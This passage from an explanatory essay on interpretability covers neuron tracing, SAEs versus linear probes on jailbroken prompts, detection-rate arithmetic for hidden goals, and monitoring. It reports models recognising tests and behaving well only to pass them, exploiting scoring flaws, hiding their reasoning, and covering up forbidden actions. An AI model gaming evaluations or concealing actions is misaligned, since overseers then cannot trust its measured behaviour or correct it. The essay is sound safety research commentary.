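The router may also account for some of the apparent cleanness. Expert neurons look very selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens they receive. But in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. This suggests that much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

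### Descriptions and prompts

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.
- A simulation used the description to predict a neuron's activation token by token. Where activations were high, putting these predictions in place of the switched-off neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
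- Agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is a weak test of a neuron's description. If a neuron responds only to Colorado but its description is "US states", the description would still score well because most random passages mention no state. DeepTech深科技 reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay, on 200 neurons, in which agents also wrote counterexamples close in meaning. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the new positive examples and 11% of the counterexamples strongly activated the neuron.

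Automatic scores can also make almost any set of units look interpretable. SAEs trained on random networks scored about as well as those trained on real ones, so a score for neurons needs a similar baseline. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline when analyzing what neurons compute. A description that accurately predicts when a neuron is active may still miss what the neuron does. For example, the existing automatic description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

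Readability may depend on the prompts as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the main reason to interpret a model is to anticipate surprising behaviour, so explanations have to work on unusual text. The post suggests testing explanations on random sequences whose pattern the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, attempts to bypass safeguards, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely. It also proposes that an explanation should help the analyst predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

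### Size, attention and testing

Tracing neurons removes reconstruction error from the MLP layers and any artifacts from dictionary training, but the graphs are still large. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 20-token prompt would involve 5.7 million neuron activations before any selection, compared with about 4,700 active features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models differ, and the dictionary is much less accurate, but the gap shows how a dictionary's sparsity reduces the number of units to trace.

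Selecting neurons by their effect on one answer helps a great deal, as with the 257 neurons for Dallas. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement sentences. The same group later built ADAG for this reason, to cluster and label the neurons automatically. Goodfire relies on AI agents, which have examined as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, according to DeepTech深科技.

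Neuron graphs don't explain attention either, because RelP freezes the attention patterns. A neuron graph for the Aunt Sally prompt, like the feature graph, would not show why the model attends where it does.

The connections in a neuron graph can also mislead. Because RelP freezes part of each neuron's nonlinearity, the connections describe the model's behaviour only near one prompt, and a large change to a neuron may have effects that the graph doesn't predict. Researchers therefore still have to check the graph by intervening on the model, and redundancy makes the results as hard to interpret as they are for features. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

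## What a partial explanation can support in safety work

Suppose a safety team worries that a model has a hidden goal, and an analyst looks for it with attribution graphs. A graph with large gaps can still be good evidence that the goal exists, but it is usually poor evidence that the model has no such goal.

### Finding a problem and finding nothing

If interventions confirm that certain features make a model deceive its users, the team has a problem to fix, even if the graph covers only 10% of the computation. The rest may contain other parts of the mechanism that matter for the repair.

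Finding nothing is informative only if the method would probably have found a problem that was there. Let $p$ be the probability of a problem before the analysis, and let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of real problems that the method finds. If there are no false alarms, the probability that a problem remains after a clean result is

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

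If 100 of 1,000 models have the problem, $p$ is 10%. A method that detects a quarter of these cases misses 75. It also finds nothing in the 900 sound models, so 75 of the 975 models with clean results, or 7.7%, have the problem. A method that detects nine cases in ten misses 10, and the risk after a clean result is 10/910, or 1.1%.

False alarms mainly affect positive results. If the weaker method also flagged 5% of the sound models, it would flag 45 of them along with 25 faulty ones, so only 36% of the models it flagged would be faulty. A suspicious graph therefore needs confirming before anyone relies on it.

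Tracing more prompts has limited benefit because graphs made with the same dictionary share its gaps. If each graph had an independent 25% chance of revealing a problem, eight graphs would reveal it about 90% of the time. But suppose the dictionary has the necessary features in only half of all cases, and each graph has a 50% chance of revealing the problem in those cases. One graph still detects a quarter of problems, but no number of graphs can detect more than half. If the risk of a problem was 10% before tracing, a clean result can't reduce it below 5.3%.

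### Why coverage is not a detection rate

A coverage score can't be used as $d$, because a replacement score of 0.61 is a share of the influence on one output rather than a share of the problems found. The harmful mechanism may run through the missing 39%, or it may be inactive on the prompt. Even if its features are in the graph, the analyst still has to recognise them.

Dictionaries are also most likely to miss rare features, and a mechanism that operates only in unusual circumstances may well depend on rare features. Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the true features. However, the detection rate could be higher than the coverage, because a hidden goal that affects many parts of a computation may be detectable from a single readable trace.

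The success rate of about one prompt in four is no better as an estimate of how often the method would detect a problem. It measures how often researchers learned something satisfying from a graph, and most of those prompts contained no problem to detect. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Such cases show that the method can work but not how often, because ten published successes could come from twelve attempts or from a thousand. On auditing, they claim only that their methods are "sometimes capable" of flagging worrying reasoning that isn't clear from a model's responses.

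Estimating $d$ requires models with known problems. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, describes an exercise in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to find out what it was. Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, notes that searching by meaning was a good baseline, so success didn't necessarily require looking inside the model.

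Anthropic has since used a similar test for a tool that has no feature dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI agents with access to these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

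Estimating $d$ precisely enough to be useful would require many such models. If a method found 9 of 10 planted problems, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ would be about 56% to 99.7%. With the same 10% prior, the risk after a clean result could then be anywhere from less than 0.1% to 4.7%.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

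### Dictionaries as a source of hypotheses

These limits matter little to someone who never planned to rely on clean results. In a spring 2025 discussion of SAEs, Marks distinguished his hopes from "enumerative safety", which requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation. He accepted that people who hoped for enumerative safety should lower their expectations, but argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

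On this view, a dictionary only has to help the analyst find explanations they might not have thought of, which other experiments can then test. If a feature is missing, the analyst loses a chance to find an explanation but isn't falsely reassured.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He expects more from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Ordinary retraining needs examples in which gender does not predict profession. With readable features, a person can find and remove the ones for gender without such examples.

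The example later became less convincing, because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concludes that the task was easier than it had seemed but the argument still holds for harder cases. One respondent questions whether those cases will arise in practice, since researchers could put the effort into creating the missing data instead.

A more general objection is that it isn't clear SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that take less compute and time, including methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. SAEs may be useful for generating hypotheses even if they explain only part of a model, but the hypotheses have to justify the time and compute spent training the SAEs and interpreting their features.

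### A test against linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already compared SAEs with an alternative that takes less compute. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAE features detected harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request.

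The alternative that needed less compute was a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The sparse probes used only one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

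The results went the other way:

- The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.
- Probes that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
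- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the model's own activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the retrained ones. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered mainly outside the training distribution, where a safety team most needs a detector to work.

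The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the two original datasets. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

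Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could spot flaws in data about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the same project, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Marks objects that sparse probing is not a fair test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers, because "harmful intent", as the dataset builders understood it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better. But they still count the result against SAEs as a practical tool, since detecting harmful intent is a task people care about.

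This experiment was one of several reasons the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering them, and problems such as feature absorption had come to light. The team still kept SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. It doubted that transcoders would transform the field either, although the experiment didn't test them.

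Linear probes are also limited, because they need labelled examples. These are easy to write for harmful requests, but nobody can label examples of a hidden goal that nobody has thought of. The experiment is therefore a good argument for using probes when a team knows what it is looking for, but it has less bearing on finding unexpected problems.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and adopted an approach it calls "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, find a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop more complex methods only when those fail. They also set a time limit for exploratory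 projects, ideally two weeks, then look for a task that could validate their findings.

The post's first reason is that models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how they are scored. The second is that the team was disappointed with progress on the ambitious programme, both its own and other people's. The obstacles it lists include the approximation error of feature dictionaries, which "shows no signs of going away", and the way models compensate for interventions.

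The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did not work better than this vector.

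The test that showed 0% misbehaviour had a low detection rate. Subtracting the steering vector made the test more sensitive, even though no one understood most of what the model was doing. The 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because subtracting a vector can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers ruling these out a core difficulty of such work.

Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had taken a similar view in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. According to the episode's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. If finding a problem depended on noticing one concept, this would detect it 81% of the time, and a clean result would lower a 10% chance that the problem exists to 2.1%. A second method that independently caught half of the remaining cases would lower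 it to about 1%. These detection rates are hoped for rather than measured, and two methods may fail on the same cases.

### The case for understanding everything

The strongest argument for the ambitious programme is that some safety claims are about everything a model might do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial. He argues that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge a model has. Even a perfectly accurate probe for known jailbreaks can't do this, because the next jailbreak may work differently.

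In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter whom others call Richard argues that breakthroughs usually come from open-ended curiosity rather than planning. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical benefits before inventing it, and to consider only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. He worries that new researchers will abandon fundamental understanding without ever having seen what pursuing it would mean. One reply is that most progress has come from incremental work, which can greatly reduce risk even if it never solves the whole problem.

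Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, the failure of dictionaries to explain a model completely would not count against the goal of doing so.

Google DeepMind doesn't rule out the success of ambitious reverse engineering either. It regards the approach as "one bet among several" and thinks researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks, not by approximation error. This seems the right standard for deciding whether a current model is safe to use. It is less suited to deciding whether to fund research that may take decades, since the early results may be useful mainly for showing what the next tools need to do. But the possibility of a complete explanation in the future doesn't make today's clean results more reassuring.

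### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes a change of direction at Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to develop attribution graphs. The team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the preceding year, it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

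Lindsey explains the shift mainly by what models now do and what safety teams now need:

- **Present-day safety work.** The company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape future models.
- **Monitoring.** Models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gives a monitor less to go on than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity have therefore become more urgent.
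- **Investigations.** AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to find out why, and explain it to the public.

These reasons would apply even if feature dictionaries worked perfectly, so the change of priorities is not in itself evidence that they have failed.

Some of Anthropic's newer tools are much simpler than a feature dictionary. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of one of them, the Jacobian lens. The lens uses a single linear map for each intermediate layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. It isn't designed to explain how one concept leads to another.

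Feature-based tools have to meet different requirements for monitoring and for investigation. A monitor needs a high detection rate and very few false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If an expert spent an hour and a half checking each alarm with an attribution graph, checking them all would take about 15,000 hours.

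An investigation starts from something the model is known to have done, so analyzing one graph at the right point may be worth an expert's afternoon. Partial coverage is less of a problem when investigators are asking what contributed to the action. It is still a problem if they want to conclude that the model had no malicious motive, because that conclusion depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.
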